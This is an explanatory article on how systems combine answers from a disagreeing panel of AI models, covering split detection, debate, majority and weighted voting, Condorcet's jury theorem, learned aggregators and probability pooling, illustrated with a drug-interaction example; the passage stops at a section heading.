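# Cautious fallback answers when an ensemble of models disagrees

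## How a panel of models splits and what a cautious answer can be

A panel, or ensemble, is a set of AI models, or several runs of one model, that answer the same question. Each model or run is called a member. People build panels because a single model can be wrong without any outward sign, and comparing its answer with others is a fairly easy way to check it. The search company Perplexity sells a panel called Model Council. According to the news article *Perplexity Launches “Model Council” to Cross-Validate AI Answers Across Top Models*, it sends one query to models such as Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.0, and another model then summarizes where they agree and differ. Other panels grade the work of AI systems.

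The models in a panel often disagree, and the system must still return something. A *split* is a panel result in which the members' answers differ by more than a set threshold. A *fallback* is the rule that determines the output when a split remains unresolved. The five main fallbacks are to return the majority answer, average the probabilities, give no answer, follow the most cautious member, or report the whole range and let the decision depend on the stakes. Defenders of these rules disagree about what agreement between models proves, how caution affects the reliability of a stated probability, and how the harm from a wrong answer compares with the harm from a missing or over-cautious one.

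Suppose three models are asked whether a patient can safely take two drugs together, and they assign "yes" probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.2. The first two estimates favor "yes", and the third favors "no".

An ensemble system handles a question in up to four stages. It collects the models' answers, checks them for a split, tries to resolve any split, and falls back if that attempt fails or the designers omitted that stage. Each stage is a separate design decision, and the fallback receives only splits that were detected but not resolved.

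Some splits come from differences in strictness rather than differences over the facts. *Office Comprehension Benchmark* (2026) uses GPT-5.4 Thinking, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 as graders and takes their majority verdict. Their disagreements did not look random, because some graders were consistently stricter than others, with Gemini apparently the strictest. *ProofAgent Harness* (Bousetouane, 2026), an open-source system for testing AI agents, creates such differences on purpose by giving the same transcript to "rigorous", "lenient" and "contrarian" language-model jurors. When models disagree about how strict to be, more facts about the question may not resolve the disagreement.

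### Detecting a split

Before a system can measure disagreement, it needs a rule for when two answers are the same. This is trivial for multiple-choice questions, but not for short factual answers. *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests* (2025) gives the example of "The early Polish state" and "Poland", which mean the same thing in context but score 0% on a measure that counts shared words. For science problems, *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency* (2026) uses a language model to compare answers, with instructions to accept 6.69 for 6.7, an equivalent algebraic expression, or another name for the same compound.

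Longer free-text answers need a looser test for whether they match. Farquhar and colleagues (2024) treat two answers as the same if each entails the other. In the version that *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification of Hallucinations in LLMs* (2026) describes, a language model compares each new answer with one representative of every existing cluster, and an answer that matches none of them starts a new cluster. *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?* (2026) instead turns each answer into a vector and groups answers whose cosine similarity (how nearly two vectors point the same way, with 1 as the maximum) exceeds 0.75.

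*Robusto-2* (2026), a comparison of people and vision-language models on driving questions, points out that a low similarity score of this kind can mean either that two answers contradict each other or that they are about different things. Its procedure therefore uses a model to decide first whether two answers address the same matter, and only then whether they agree. A panel member that declines to answer is excluded at the first step, so its refusal does not count as disagreement with the others.

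If the matcher is too strict, it reports splits between models that actually agree, and if it is too loose, it misses real splits. *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests* uses a small model for matching that tends to be too strict. Where it disagreed with a much larger model, it had mostly rejected unobvious rewordings of a correct answer. A panel with such a matcher would fall back more often than it needs to.

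A threshold then sets how much difference is too much. For votes, the threshold can be a required share of the members. *(Towards) Scalable Reliable Automated Evaluation with Large Language Models* (2026) asks several models which of two items is better, considers thresholds of 100%, 90%, 75% and 50%, and declares a draw when too few models favour the same item. If the three members in the drug example voted, "yes" would get two of the three votes, or 67%, which is a win at the 50% threshold and a draw at 75%.

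For numerical answers, ProofAgent Harness takes the highest score minus the lowest. Its jurors mark an agent from 0 to 10 on each metric $m$, and the metric counts as contested when

$$\Delta_m = \max_j s_{j,m} - \min_j s_{j,m} > \theta,$$

where $s_{j,m}$ is the score from juror $j$ and $\theta$ is the threshold. The same rule applied to the drug example gives 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7, which is a split if $\theta$ is 0.5 and no split if it is 0.75.

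This rule is easy to compute, but it uses only the highest and lowest probabilities. Probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.2 have the same range as 0.9, 0.2 and 0.2, although most models consider the event likely in the first case and unlikely in the second. Adding a member can widen the range but never narrow it, so a panel of ten will cross a fixed threshold more often than a panel of three drawn from the same models. The rule also treats a gap of 0.09 the same everywhere on the scale, but the odds of the event grow elevenfold between 0.01 and 0.10, which matters a good deal if the event is a fatal drug reaction.

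The quantity that the members report can mislead as well. Epstein (2026), in *Thumb on the scale*, a preprint without peer review, had four AI judges rule on players' actions in a wargame. For each action a judge set a difficulty and a modifier, and the action succeeded if the roll of a 20-sided die plus the modifier reached the difficulty. On one action the four judges returned these rulings:

| Difficulty | Modifier | Lowest winning roll | Probability of success |
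|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | +3 | 11 | 0.50 |
| 11 | +3 | 8 | 0.65 |
| 17 | +9 | 8 | 0.65 |
| 12 | +6 | 6 | 0.75 |

The judges seem to disagree sharply on difficulty, with values from 11 to 17, but their implied probabilities run only from 0.50 to 0.75. The judges who said 11 and 17 imply the same probability because their modifiers offset the difference in difficulty. The highest and lowest probabilities come from the judges who said 14 and 12. Epstein calls the four rulings "close agreement", which is generous, since the probabilities differ by up to 0.25 and a threshold of 0.2 would still flag a split. But the argument for converting rulings to probabilities before comparing them holds, and this case is not unusual. Epstein's panel returned the median of its members' views, and on 307 of 378 actions, taking the medians of difficulty and modifier separately gave a different ruling from taking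 the median of the implied probabilities.

Even on the better scale, the width of a split barely predicted whether the panel's ruling would depart from the outcome under the game's fixed rulebook. Epstein expected departures to be most likely where disagreement was wide, but the panel departed on 9.1% of actions where its members were close together and 10.5% where they were far apart, and the correlation was 0.02. The evidence comes from nine runs of a single exercise with no correct answers, and one die roll is a coarse test of a changed probability. Still, the result gives some reason not to treat the size of a split as a measure of how fragile the answer is.

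### Trying to resolve it

Once a system has found a split, it can look for new evidence, call in a judge or let the members discuss. Some systems have a supervising model search for the evidence. ProofAgent Harness offers two forms of discussion. In its "Delphi" mode, each juror reads the others' reasoning and then scores one more time. In its "debate" mode, this can go on for several rounds. A third setting skips discussion.

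When models discuss a disagreement, the discussion needs a stopping point. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) set a limit of five turns. They paired GPT-4o with Claude Sonnet 4, and GLM-4.6 with Kimi K2 Thinking, on hard multiple-choice questions where exactly one of the two models had the right answer. At each turn, a model could keep its answer or adopt the other's. If the answers still differed after the last turn, a weaker model chose between them based on the transcript.

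Very few splits lasted that long, since both pairs reached agreement in at least 96% of cases. They often agreed on a wrong answer, which Jiang and colleagues call an "agreement trap". The weaker judge almost always accepted the agreed answer, and its accuracy averaged 62.1%, compared with 49.2% after a conventional debate in which neither side could concede. The stronger member of each pair did slightly better with its original answer, which was right 64.6% of the time on average, but a designer would have to know in advance which member was stronger. A resolution step can therefore remove nearly all need for a fallback without making the answers much more accurate, so the number of splits it ends is a poor measure of how well it works.

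ProofAgent Harness produces a score even if its jurors still disagree after the last round. It takes the median of their final scores and attaches a confidence of one minus a tenth of their range. If the jurors end on 9, 8 and 2, the score is 8 and the confidence is 0.3, so the output still shows the disagreement.

### How systems end in practice

Motger, Oriol and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies*, reviewed 141 studies from 2023 to 2025 in which language models debate one another. The studies describe 151 distinct systems, of which only 97 spell out how they arrive at a final answer. Among those 97, the shares are:

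| How the system ends | Share |
|---|---|
| Majority vote | 46.4% |
| Consensus | 20.6% |
| A judge evaluates the arguments | 13.4% |
| Scoring of the candidate answers | 10.3% |
| Weighted vote | 5.2% |
| Average of numerical answers | 4.1% |

"Majority" here means the answer with the most votes, which is strictly a plurality. With three or more possible answers, a panel can split three ways and leave no answer with more than half the votes. Consensus alone is not a reliable fallback, because a system that waits for unanimity but limits the number of rounds needs another rule if the panel reaches the limit without agreeing. Of the 151 systems, 4.0% mostly try for collective agreement and call a judge only after a tie or a failure to agree.

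The six shares add up to 100%, and none of them is for giving no answer. Caution is rare in the survey. One system leaves the final decision to the user and another returns the output of a designated "harmless agent"; both are in a small residual group. The surveyed systems usually resolve a lasting split by counting votes. Motger and colleagues finished collecting studies in July 2025, so newer systems may differ.

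### Four meanings of "cautious"

A designer who wants a more careful method than voting has to define "careful", because the word covers at least four behaviours, and each gives a different output for the drug question.

| Meaning of "cautious" | Output for 0.9, 0.8 and 0.2 |
|---|---|
| Silence | No answer, or a referral to a pharmacist |
| A probability nearer 0.5 | 0.63, the mean of the three |
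| The answer with the mildest worst consequence | "Treat the combination as unsafe", on the strength of the 0.2 |
| A range | "Between 0.2 and 0.9" |

A plain majority vote would return "yes, safe".

The answer with the mildest worst consequence can be the low probability or the high one, depending on what "yes" means. If "yes" means the drug is safe, a wrong "yes" could poison the patient, while a wrong "no" would delay her treatment or leave her with a second-best drug, so the system acts on 0.2. If the question were instead whether she has sepsis, missing it would be the worse error, and the same rule would pick 0.9.

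The four behaviours are also distinct. An output of 0.2 helps avoid harm, but it is quite a bold probability estimate because it puts the chance of danger at 80% when two of the three members rate danger as unlikely. An output of 0.63 is a modest estimate, but a reader who treats anything above even odds as permission will take both drugs.

The panel's rule will usually have to decide when to abstain, because the individual models may not abstain on their own. Epstein's judges could answer "not sure", which applied whenever a judge's reported confidence fell below 0.4. No judge used that option in 1,511 rulings, and the lowest reported confidence was 0.56.

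### Scoring a cautious answer

The *Brier score* is the squared difference between a stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no". Lower scores are better. If the two drugs turn out to be safe together, the member that answered 0.9 scores (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 and the member that answered 0.2 scores 0.64. A system that always answers 0.5 scores 0.25 whatever the outcome.

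*Coverage* is the share of questions that the system answers. A system that answers 70 of 100 has a coverage of 70%. Its Brier score comes from those 70 questions alone, and the system may have skipped the hard ones, so the score means little without the coverage.

*Calibration* is how closely stated probabilities match observed frequencies. If a system gives "yes" a probability of 0.8 on each of a hundred questions and the answer to 80 of them is "yes", it is calibrated at that level. If the answer to only 60 is "yes", it is overconfident.

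A cautious system needs more than calibration, because a forecaster can be calibrated without knowing anything about the case at hand. Suppose it rains on 30 days in 100. A forecaster who says 0.3 every morning is perfectly calibrated, but her forecasts don't help anyone decide which days to take an umbrella. Her average Brier score is 0.3 × 0.49 + 0.7 × 0.09 = 0.21. A colleague who can partly distinguish wet days from dry ones says 0.6 on 40 days, 24 of them wet, and 0.1 on the other 60, 6 of them wet. He is also calibrated, but his Brier score is 0.15, which is lower and therefore better.

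A panel can likewise be calibrated by returning the base rate, without distinguishing between cases. If the correct answer to half of its split questions is "yes", a system that returns 0.5 at every split is perfectly calibrated on those questions, but it gives the patient with the two drugs the same answer as every other patient whose question split the panel.

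## Answering by majority vote

In the drug example, a majority vote returns "yes" by two votes to one. One argument for voting is that the person asking usually has to act. The patient must decide tonight whether to take both drugs, and without an answer she has to guess. Voting is also easy to run and explain. *Wisdom of the AI Crowd (AI-CROWD) for Ground Truth Approximation* (2026), a protocol for labelling texts with eleven language models, uses a simple majority partly because this method needs no training data and has no settings to tune.

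The main argument is about accuracy: under the right conditions, a majority is right more often than any of its members.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, published the result in 1785. In the version that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* gives, a group votes on a question with two possible answers, one of them correct. Every voter is right with the same probability $p$, which is greater than ½, and the voters are right or wrong independently of one another. The probability that the majority is right then increases with the (odd) number of voters $n$ and approaches 1. That probability is

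$$P_n = \sum_{k=(n+1)/2}^{n} \binom{n}{k}\, p^k (1-p)^{n-k}.$$

If three members are each right 80% of the time, there are four possible outcomes:

| Members who are right | Probability | Majority |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.512 | Right |
| 2 | 0.384 | Right |
| 1 | 0.096 | Wrong |
| 0 | 0.008 | Wrong |

If three members are each right 80% of the time and err independently, the majority is right with probability 0.512 (all three right) + 0.384 (exactly two right) = 0.896. With five members, the probability is 0.942, so the error rate falls from 20% for one member to 10.4% for three and 5.8% for five. Real panels gain less if their members tend to make the same mistakes, as models with similar training often do.

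The two middle rows of the same table add up to 0.48, so this panel splits on 48% of questions even though its members are competent and independent. A split alone therefore doesn't show that the vote has failed. When the panel splits, the majority is still right 80% of the time (0.384 / 0.48).

That 80% is the relevant figure for a fallback, which only receives questions that split the panel. The 89.6% figure includes the unanimous questions, on which the panel is right 98.5% of the time and needs no fallback. A 2–1 vote is thus only as reliable as one member is on an average question, but it is still better than picking one of the three members at random, which would be right on 60% of the split questions.

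Larger panels can produce more convincing splits. List (2004), in *On the significance of the absolute margin*, re-examines a formula of Condorcet's in which the reliability of a majority depends only on the members' competence and on its lead in votes, $d$. Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026), in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, write it as

$$P(\text{majority is right} \mid d) = \frac{1}{1 + \left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^{d}}.$$

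At $p$ = 0.8, the majority is right 80% of the time whether the vote is 2–1 or 51–50. A 6–3 vote has the same two-thirds share as 2–1, but its majority is right 98.5% of the time because it leads by three votes instead of one. A threshold set as a share of the votes, such as 75%, therefore requires quite different levels of evidence from small and large panels.

### Larger panels disagree more

Sasahara, Naito and Fujie use Condorcet's model to calculate how often a user will see the panel disagree. They define "visible dissent" as a split with at least two votes on each side. Three votes can't split that way, so the 48% above consists entirely of cases with a lone dissenter. With five members that are each right 80% of the time, visible dissent occurs on 25.6% of questions. With twenty members that are each right 90% of the time, the majority is right on more than 99.999% of questions, yet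 visible dissent occurs on about 61%.

As a panel grows, the probabilities of visible dissent and of a correct majority both approach 1, but at different rates. Ignoring slower-changing factors, the chance of a wrong majority shrinks like $(\sqrt{4p(1-p)})^{n}$, and the chance of a unanimous or nearly unanimous vote shrinks like $p^n$. The two rates are equal when $4p(1-p) = p^2$, or $p = 0.8$. At that accuracy or above, a correct majority is always more likely than visible dissent. Below it, dissent eventually catches up, first at 32 members for an accuracy of 0.75, 14 for 0.7 and 6 for 0.6.

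A panel can be both divided and right, and usually is. With 14 members at an accuracy of 0.7, the probability of visible dissent is 0.953, that of a correct majority is 0.938, and that of both together is 0.89. Adding members beyond this crossing still makes the majority more reliable. The result mostly matters for what a system shows its users, who may lose trust in a good panel if they take each split as a sign of failure.

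The 0.8 figure also applies to members' accuracy on a single question, which a benchmark average doesn't show. If members' accuracy is 0.51 on half the questions and 0.89 on the other half, it averages 0.7, but with 14 members a correct majority is still the more likely outcome. Sasahara and colleagues derive these results from the model and simulations, and have not tested them on real panels.

The rate of disagreement doesn't show whether the members are competent, so a designer needs other evidence of that. In a panel of three, members who are right only 20% of the time split on 48% of questions, the same rate as members who are right 80% of the time. The majority of the weaker panel is right on just 10.4% of questions.

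### Voting over samples from one model

Much of the practice of voting comes from self-consistency, a method Wang and colleagues introduced in 2022. The system samples several chains of reasoning from one model, with some randomness so they differ, and returns the most common final answer. An early result made the method attractive. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), Google's PaLM-540B model solved 56.5% of the problems in GSM8K, a school mathematics benchmark, with one chain and 74.4% with a vote over 40 chains.

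Repeated samples from a fixed model, prompt and settings satisfy Condorcet's independence condition for any one question, but they can easily fail the competence condition. If the model's most likely answer is wrong, more samples make the vote more likely to be wrong. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) calls this "backfire". In its comparison of a 64-sample vote with a single answer, backfire occurred for two small models on 56.6% and 65.7% of the questions in GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science problems. These percentages don't measure the net loss in accuracy, because voting can lower accuracy by at most 10 points on a question the model gets right 10% of the time, but can raise it by up to 40 points on one it gets right 60% of the time.

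The absolute gains have also shrunk as models have improved. *Self-Consistency Is Losing Its Edge* (2025) found that accuracy levelled off early with modern models and in some configurations fell at high sample counts. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, compared one answer with a vote over eight on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems. Voting added 1.1 percentage points for models that reason at length before answering and 3.5 for models that don't. It removed about a quarter of the errors in both groups, but the gain was smaller for the reasoning models because they made fewer errors to begin with.

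*Debate or Vote* (2025) separates the effect of collecting several answers from the effect of discussing them, and finds that voting accounts for most of the gain researchers had attributed to debate between models. For Qwen2.5-7B, average accuracy over seven benchmarks rose from 72.1% with a single agent to 76.9% with a vote and no discussion.

### What a vote discards

A vote ignores each member's confidence in its answer. Probabilities of 0.51, 0.51 and 0.01 that the drugs are safe produce the same "yes" as 0.9, 0.8 and 0.2.

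Defenders of voting can reply that weighting votes by a model's confidence often adds little. Althoubi tested seven ways of doing this on eight models and five benchmarks. None of the 280 combinations was significantly better than the plain vote after correction for the number of tests. The weighted and plain votes chose the same answer 98.5% of the time, and when they differed, the weighted vote was right only 56.3% of the time. This is good evidence against weighting repeated samples from one model. The evidence is weaker for panels of different models, whose confidence may vary much more in reliability.

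A member's past accuracy gives a better-founded weight. Suppose a member is right with probability $p_i$ whichever answer is correct. Its "yes" is then $p_i/(1-p_i)$ times as likely when the truth is "yes" as when it is "no". For independent members these ratios multiply, so their logarithms add, and each vote should have the weight

$$w_i = \log\frac{p_i}{1-p_i}.$$

*Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) derives this weighted vote as the rule with the lowest probability of error when members are independent and both answers are equally likely in advance. *Counting Moves, Weighing Voices* (2026) traces it to Nitzan and Paroush (1982) and notes that the plain vote is the special case with equal weights.

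The weights matter when members differ in accuracy. If one member is right 90% of the time and the other two 60%, a plain vote is right 79.2% of the time, less often than the best member alone. The weighted vote always matches the best member's answer, because that member's weight of 2.20 exceeds the others' combined 0.81. In the drug example, if the two members that vote "yes" are each right 80% of the time, the third can outweigh them only if it is right more than 94% of the time. A member that is right less than half the time gets a negative weight, so its vote counts against the answer it names.

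The same calculation can include how common each answer is. If only one in ten such drug pairs is safe and each member is right 80% of the time, a pair with a 2–1 vote for "safe" has a 31% probability of being safe.

Someone has to measure the models' accuracies, which takes many questions with known answers. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2025) avoids the need for known answers by using the correlations between models' answers over many questions, and its methods beat the plain majority vote in every setting tested. *A Jury, Not an Electorate* (2026) also estimates reliability without known answers.

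A majority vote also doesn't account for how harmful each kind of error is. One remedy is to require more votes for the conclusion that is more dangerous if wrong. If "safe" needs all three votes, members who are right 80% of the time will wrongly clear a dangerous pair 0.8% of the time, compared with 10.4% under majority vote. They will also clear a safe pair only 51.2% of the time, compared with 89.6%, so the number of votes required should depend on how much harm each mistake does.

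A vote on more than two possible answers may leave none of them with a majority, but a plurality vote usually still produces a winner. List and Goodin (2001) extended Condorcet's theorem to plurality votes. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, they showed that a large enough group of independent, equally able voters will almost certainly choose correctly if each is more likely to pick the right answer than any particular wrong one. Voters who are right 40% of the time meet this condition if they pick each of three wrong answers 20% of the time.

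Small panels get little of this benefit. Three such members give three different answers 34% of the time, and if the system breaks those ties at random, its overall accuracy is 44.8%, barely above one member's 40%. On the tied questions, a random choice is right only 29% of the time. Some tie-breaking rules are unrelated to the question. *Wisdom of the AI Crowd (AI-CROWD) for Ground Truth Approximation*, for example, resolves ties "lexicographically", or roughly in alphabetical order. Weighted votes do better here because they rarely tie exactly. Members can also rank the possible answers, which has brought modest gains over plurality in self-consistency, according to *When Does Delegation Beat Majority?* (2026).

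### Replacing the vote with a learned aggregator

Weighting votes cannot help much if the right answer comes from a minority whose members have no better record than the rest. An alternative is a learned aggregator, a model trained to choose or write the final answer from everything the members produced, including their reasoning. *The Majority is not always right* (2025) uses reinforcement learning to train a language model as an aggregator that can combine the candidate solutions into a new one.

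Kallem (2026), in *Learning to Trust the Crowd*, built a "consensus engine" that instead selects one of the answers from a panel of three small open-weight models, Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2-7B. For each answer, the engine computes how similar it is to the others, how coherent its reasoning is according to a checking model, how confident the model that produced it is, and how accurate that model was on the training questions. The best version passes these features through a graph neural network, which links similar answers so that evidence about one affects the score of another.

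Kallem tested the engine on four benchmarks, with 800 questions from each for training and validation and 200 for testing. Average accuracy was as follows:

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Majority vote | 52.2% |
| Self-consistency, five samples from Llama-3-8B | 54.6% |
| Best single model for each benchmark | 55.6% |
| Consensus engine | 60.3% |

The engine beats the majority vote by 8.1 points, partly because it saw correct answers in training. Choosing the single model that did best on the training questions also beats the vote, by 3.4 points, so the engine's gain of about 4.6 points over that model is a fairer measure of what the engine adds. The panel was also poorly suited to voting, since a randomly chosen member was right less than half the time on three of the four benchmarks.

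Some test questions offered both a plausible falsehood and a non-committal option such as "I don't know". The majority vote chose the falsehood on 36.4% of these questions, while the engine did so on 26.1%.

These numbers warrant caution. With 200 questions, an accuracy near 50% has a standard error of about 3.5 points, and on one benchmark the engine's lead over the best single model is about six questions. Two of Kallem's three worked examples describe a correct minority of two models, which is impossible in a panel of three. The paper is a single-author preprint, and the result needs replication on stronger models.

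Even if the gain holds up, the engine needs labelled questions similar to those it will be used on, and Kallem notes that it needs retraining or adapting whenever a member model changes. A plain vote needs no retraining, so a new model can be added the same day.

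## Answering by averaging probabilities

A *pool* is a single probability that a system computes from its members' probabilities. The simplest pool is their mean. In the drug example, the mean is (0.9 + 0.8 + 0.2) / 3 = 0.633, so the patient gets a hesitant "yes".

Unlike a vote, the mean reflects each member's confidence. The panel at 0.51, 0.51 and 0.01 votes "yes", but its mean is 0.343, which leans toward "no". The mean also moves further toward the middle when the members differ more. Three members at 0.9 have a mean of 0.9. If one of them drops to 0.8, the mean is 0.867, and if it drops to 0.2, the mean is 0.667.

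An average changes gradually as the members' probabilities change. A member that shifts from 0.51 to 0.49 can reverse a vote, but the same shift moves the mean of three members by less than 0.01. If the system averages whether or not the members agree, the threshold for disagreement also matters less, because cases just above and just below it get nearly the same output.

### What averaging guarantees

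The mean comes with a guarantee about the Brier score that holds on every question. Suppose the members state probabilities $f_1, \dots, f_n$ with mean $\bar f$, and the outcome $o$ is 1 or 0. Each member's error has two parts, the error of the mean and the member's distance from the mean:

$$f_i - o = (\bar f - o) + (f_i - \bar f).$$

Squaring both sides and averaging over the members gives

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_i (f_i - o)^2 = (\bar f - o)^2 + \frac{1}{n}\sum_i (f_i - \bar f)^2 + 2(\bar f - o)\,\frac{1}{n}\sum_i (f_i - \bar f).$$

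The last term is zero because distances from a mean always add up to zero. Rearranging the rest gives

$$(\bar f - o)^2 = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i (f_i - o)^2 - \frac{1}{n}\sum_i (f_i - \bar f)^2.$$

In words, the mean's Brier score equals the members' average Brier score minus the variance of their forecasts. The drug example works out as follows:

| | Score if the drugs are safe | Score if they are not |
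|---|---|---|
| Member at 0.9 | 0.010 | 0.810 |
| Member at 0.8 | 0.040 | 0.640 |
| Member at 0.2 | 0.640 | 0.040 |
| Average of the three scores | 0.230 | 0.497 |
| The mean forecast, 0.633 | 0.134 | 0.401 |
| Gain from averaging | 0.096 | 0.096 |

The gain is the same in both columns because the variance depends only on the forecasts. A system can therefore calculate the gain before anyone knows the answer.

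Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025) use Jensen's inequality to make the same argument in *AIA Forecaster*, a technical report on a forecasting system from the investment firm Bridgewater. They compare forecasting 0.5 with forecasting either 1 or 0 with equal probability. The first scores 0.25 and the second scores 0.5 on average. The difference, 0.25, is the variance of the two extreme forecasts.

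All this compares the mean with the average member, or equivalently with a member picked at random. It does not prove that the mean beats the best member. On a single yes-or-no question the mean can't, because it lies between the lowest and highest forecasts, so some member is always at least as close to the outcome. If the two drugs are safe, the forecasts of 0.9 and 0.8 both score better than the mean.

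Over many questions, the mean can beat every member if different members are best on different questions. Suppose the answer to two questions is "yes", and one member gives "yes" probabilities of 0.9 and then 0.5, while the other gives 0.5 and then 0.9. Each member has an average squared error of 0.13, while the mean, which is 0.7 both times, has an error of 0.09. If one member is consistently much better than the others, the mean is usually worse than that member alone.

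A large gain from averaging doesn't mean the panel is good. If the correct answer is "yes" and two members each assign it a probability of 0.9, they score 0.01 with or without averaging. Adding a third member that assigns it 0.1 raises the gain from zero to 0.142, but the members' average score worsens to 0.277 and the pool's score worsens to 0.134.

Tests on real panels fit this pattern. Schoenegger, Tuminauskaite and colleagues (2024), in *Wisdom of the Silicon Crowd*, put 31 questions from a live forecasting tournament to twelve language models from 2023 and took the median of their forecasts. The median scored 0.20, while the models averaged about 0.23. Three models beat the median, and GPT-4 did best at 0.15. With only 31 questions, some of GPT-4's lead may be luck, and the only significant differences between models involved the weakest one.

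In *ForecastBench*, a benchmark of questions about future events, Karger, Chen and colleagues (2024) tried several pools of their three best models on an older question set. The pools scored between 0.194 and 0.197, where lower is better. The three models scored 0.178, 0.207 and 0.214 individually, so the pools did slightly better than the models' average of 0.200 but worse than the best model. Each score has a margin of error of about 0.024, which is larger than any difference between the pools and the best model.

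When the members are repeated runs of one model, the identity also shows how many runs are worth doing. If single runs on a question are independent and have variance $\sigma^2$, averaging $n$ of them gives an expected gain of $(1 - 1/n)\,\sigma^2$. Three runs capture two-thirds of the possible gain, five capture 80% and ten 90%. Alur and colleagues found a curve of about this shape on 1,610 questions from prediction markets, with steep improvement up to five forecasts and modest improvement from five to fifteen. Extra runs can't reduce the remaining error, which is the error of the model's own average forecast.

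### The equal weight view

Averaging treats every member as equally credible. Philosophers have long disputed whether a person should do the same when someone equally competent disagrees with her. In *Reflection and Disagreement*, Elga (2006) imagines two friends who study the same crime statistics and reach opposite conclusions about whether the death penalty deterred crime in Texas in the 1980s. Each considers the other an "epistemic peer", meaning someone as good as she is at judging such claims. According to Elga's "equal weight view", each should give the other's assessment the same weight as her own.

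Elga's main argument is that it leads to an absurd result if a person is allowed to favour her own view whenever she and a peer disagree. After enough disagreements, she could conclude that her peer made most of the mistakes, and so that she is the better judge, without having checked a single answer. The same error can occur in a panel of models if the designer always sides with one model in a split and then counts those splits as its successes. The model builds up an excellent record that isn't evidence of its accuracy.

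Christensen (2007) argues for a similar policy in *Epistemology of Disagreement*, because people have limited evidence and sometimes respond to it badly, and a rational person allows for both. On this view, someone with no reason to think her own judgement more reliable than a peer's should come close to splitting the difference.

Critics object that splitting the difference throws away evidence. Christensen (2011), in *Disagreement, question-begging and epistemic self-criticism*, discusses a case in which two peers, Right and Wrong, see the same evidence, which supports a probability of 0.2. Right says 0.2 and Wrong says 0.8. If they give each other's opinions equal weight, both move to 0.5. The critics argue that the original evidence still supports 0.2, so considering it together with the disagreement between two competent people should give a result below 0.5.

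Christensen's reply rests on a requirement of independence, under which people must not rely on their own initial reasoning about the disputed question when they judge how far to trust an opposing view. Right wants to discount Wrong's view because the evidence supports 0.2, but Wrong can discount Right's view in the same way, and just as sincerely. Neither has an independent reason to think the other made the mistake.

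The reply is more convincing for a panel than for a person. Right can at least see the evidence, but a fallback that receives only 0.2 and 0.8 cannot tell which member read the evidence correctly. A system can add a model that reads both members' reasoning, but it is then reopening the question and attempting a resolution step. Experiments can measure whether such a model can identify the member that read the evidence correctly.

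Equal weight does not by itself require the arithmetic mean. Weatherson (2013, *Disagreements, Philosophical and Otherwise*) takes the view to mean that a person should move halfway to her peer's probability, which for two people is the mean, but Elga's wording fits any pooling rule that treats the members alike. Elga also extends the view to advisers who are better or worse judges than oneself, which for a panel amounts to unequal weights. He notes that with many peers one would have to consider how independently they reached their conclusions. If the members at 0.9 and 0.8 are closely related models, together they should count for less than two independent members.

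*More hope for conciliationism* describes the attention the view has since received as largely negative. One difficulty Weatherson raises is that the view undermines itself, because a believer who learns that many of her peers reject it must become less confident in it. Panels avoid this problem because a fallback rule has no beliefs about itself. However, the members must still be peers, and a designer with good records of each model's accuracy has little reason to weight them equally.

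### Mean, median or log odds

The three common pools treat a lone dissenter quite differently. The median is the middle forecast, which in the drug example is 0.8. A *trimmed mean* drops the highest and lowest forecasts and averages the rest, so with three members it is the same as the median. The third pool averages log odds. It converts each probability to odds, takes the logarithm, averages, and converts back:

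$$\log\frac{\hat p}{1-\hat p} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \log\frac{p_i}{1-p_i}.$$

The drug panel's odds are 9, 4 and ¼. Averaging their logarithms and converting back gives the cube root of their product, 2.08, which corresponds to a probability of 0.675.

The differences grow if the dissenter becomes surer of danger while the other two members stay at 0.9 and 0.8:

| Dissenter's probability of "safe" | Mean | Median | Mean of log odds |
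|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.633 | 0.8 | 0.675 |
| 0.01 | 0.570 | 0.8 | 0.416 |
| 0.001 | 0.567 | 0.8 | 0.248 |

The median does not respond to how extreme a single outlier is. This suits a panel in which outliers are usually mistakes, such as a model misreading the name of a drug. But the median is a poor choice for a cautious fallback, because it discards a well-founded warning from one member out of three.

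In an ensemble of three, one dissenting model can lower the mean probability by at most a third, however confident it is. Averaging therefore suits a designer who doesn't know whether the dissenting model has detected something the others missed or has made an error.

The mean of log odds treats the step from 0.01 to 0.001 as large, since the odds fall about tenfold. This makes sense if a member gives such a number only when it has strong evidence, such as a documented fatal interaction. If members output extreme numbers without such evidence, a single one can dominate the pool. A member that outputs exactly 0 forces the result to 0 unless another outputs exactly 1, so systems that use this pool need to limit how extreme a forecast can be. When the dissenter is at 0.2, the member at 0.9 is the most extreme, so this pool is closer to "yes" than the arithmetic mean.

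Only the arithmetic mean has the Brier guarantee. If the drugs turn out to be unsafe, the median scores 0.64, worse than the members' average of 0.497. The mean of log odds scores 0.456 in that case, but in other cases it can also score worse than the members' average. For example, it combines forecasts of 0.5, 0.5 and 0.001 into 0.091, which scores 0.826 if the answer is "yes", while the members average 0.499.

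The choice of average seems to matter most when a panel contains erratic members. Alur and colleagues compared means and medians of human forecasts on ForecastBench, where lower scores are better. For members of the public, the median scored 0.1450 and the mean 0.1586. For superforecasters, people with a strong record in forecasting tournaments, the gap was much smaller, at 0.1110 against 0.1123. Public groups probably include more careless answers, which a median screens out. For Karger and colleagues' pools of three models, the median scored 0.197 and the mean of log odds 0.194, a difference within the margin of error.

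### The AIA Forecaster

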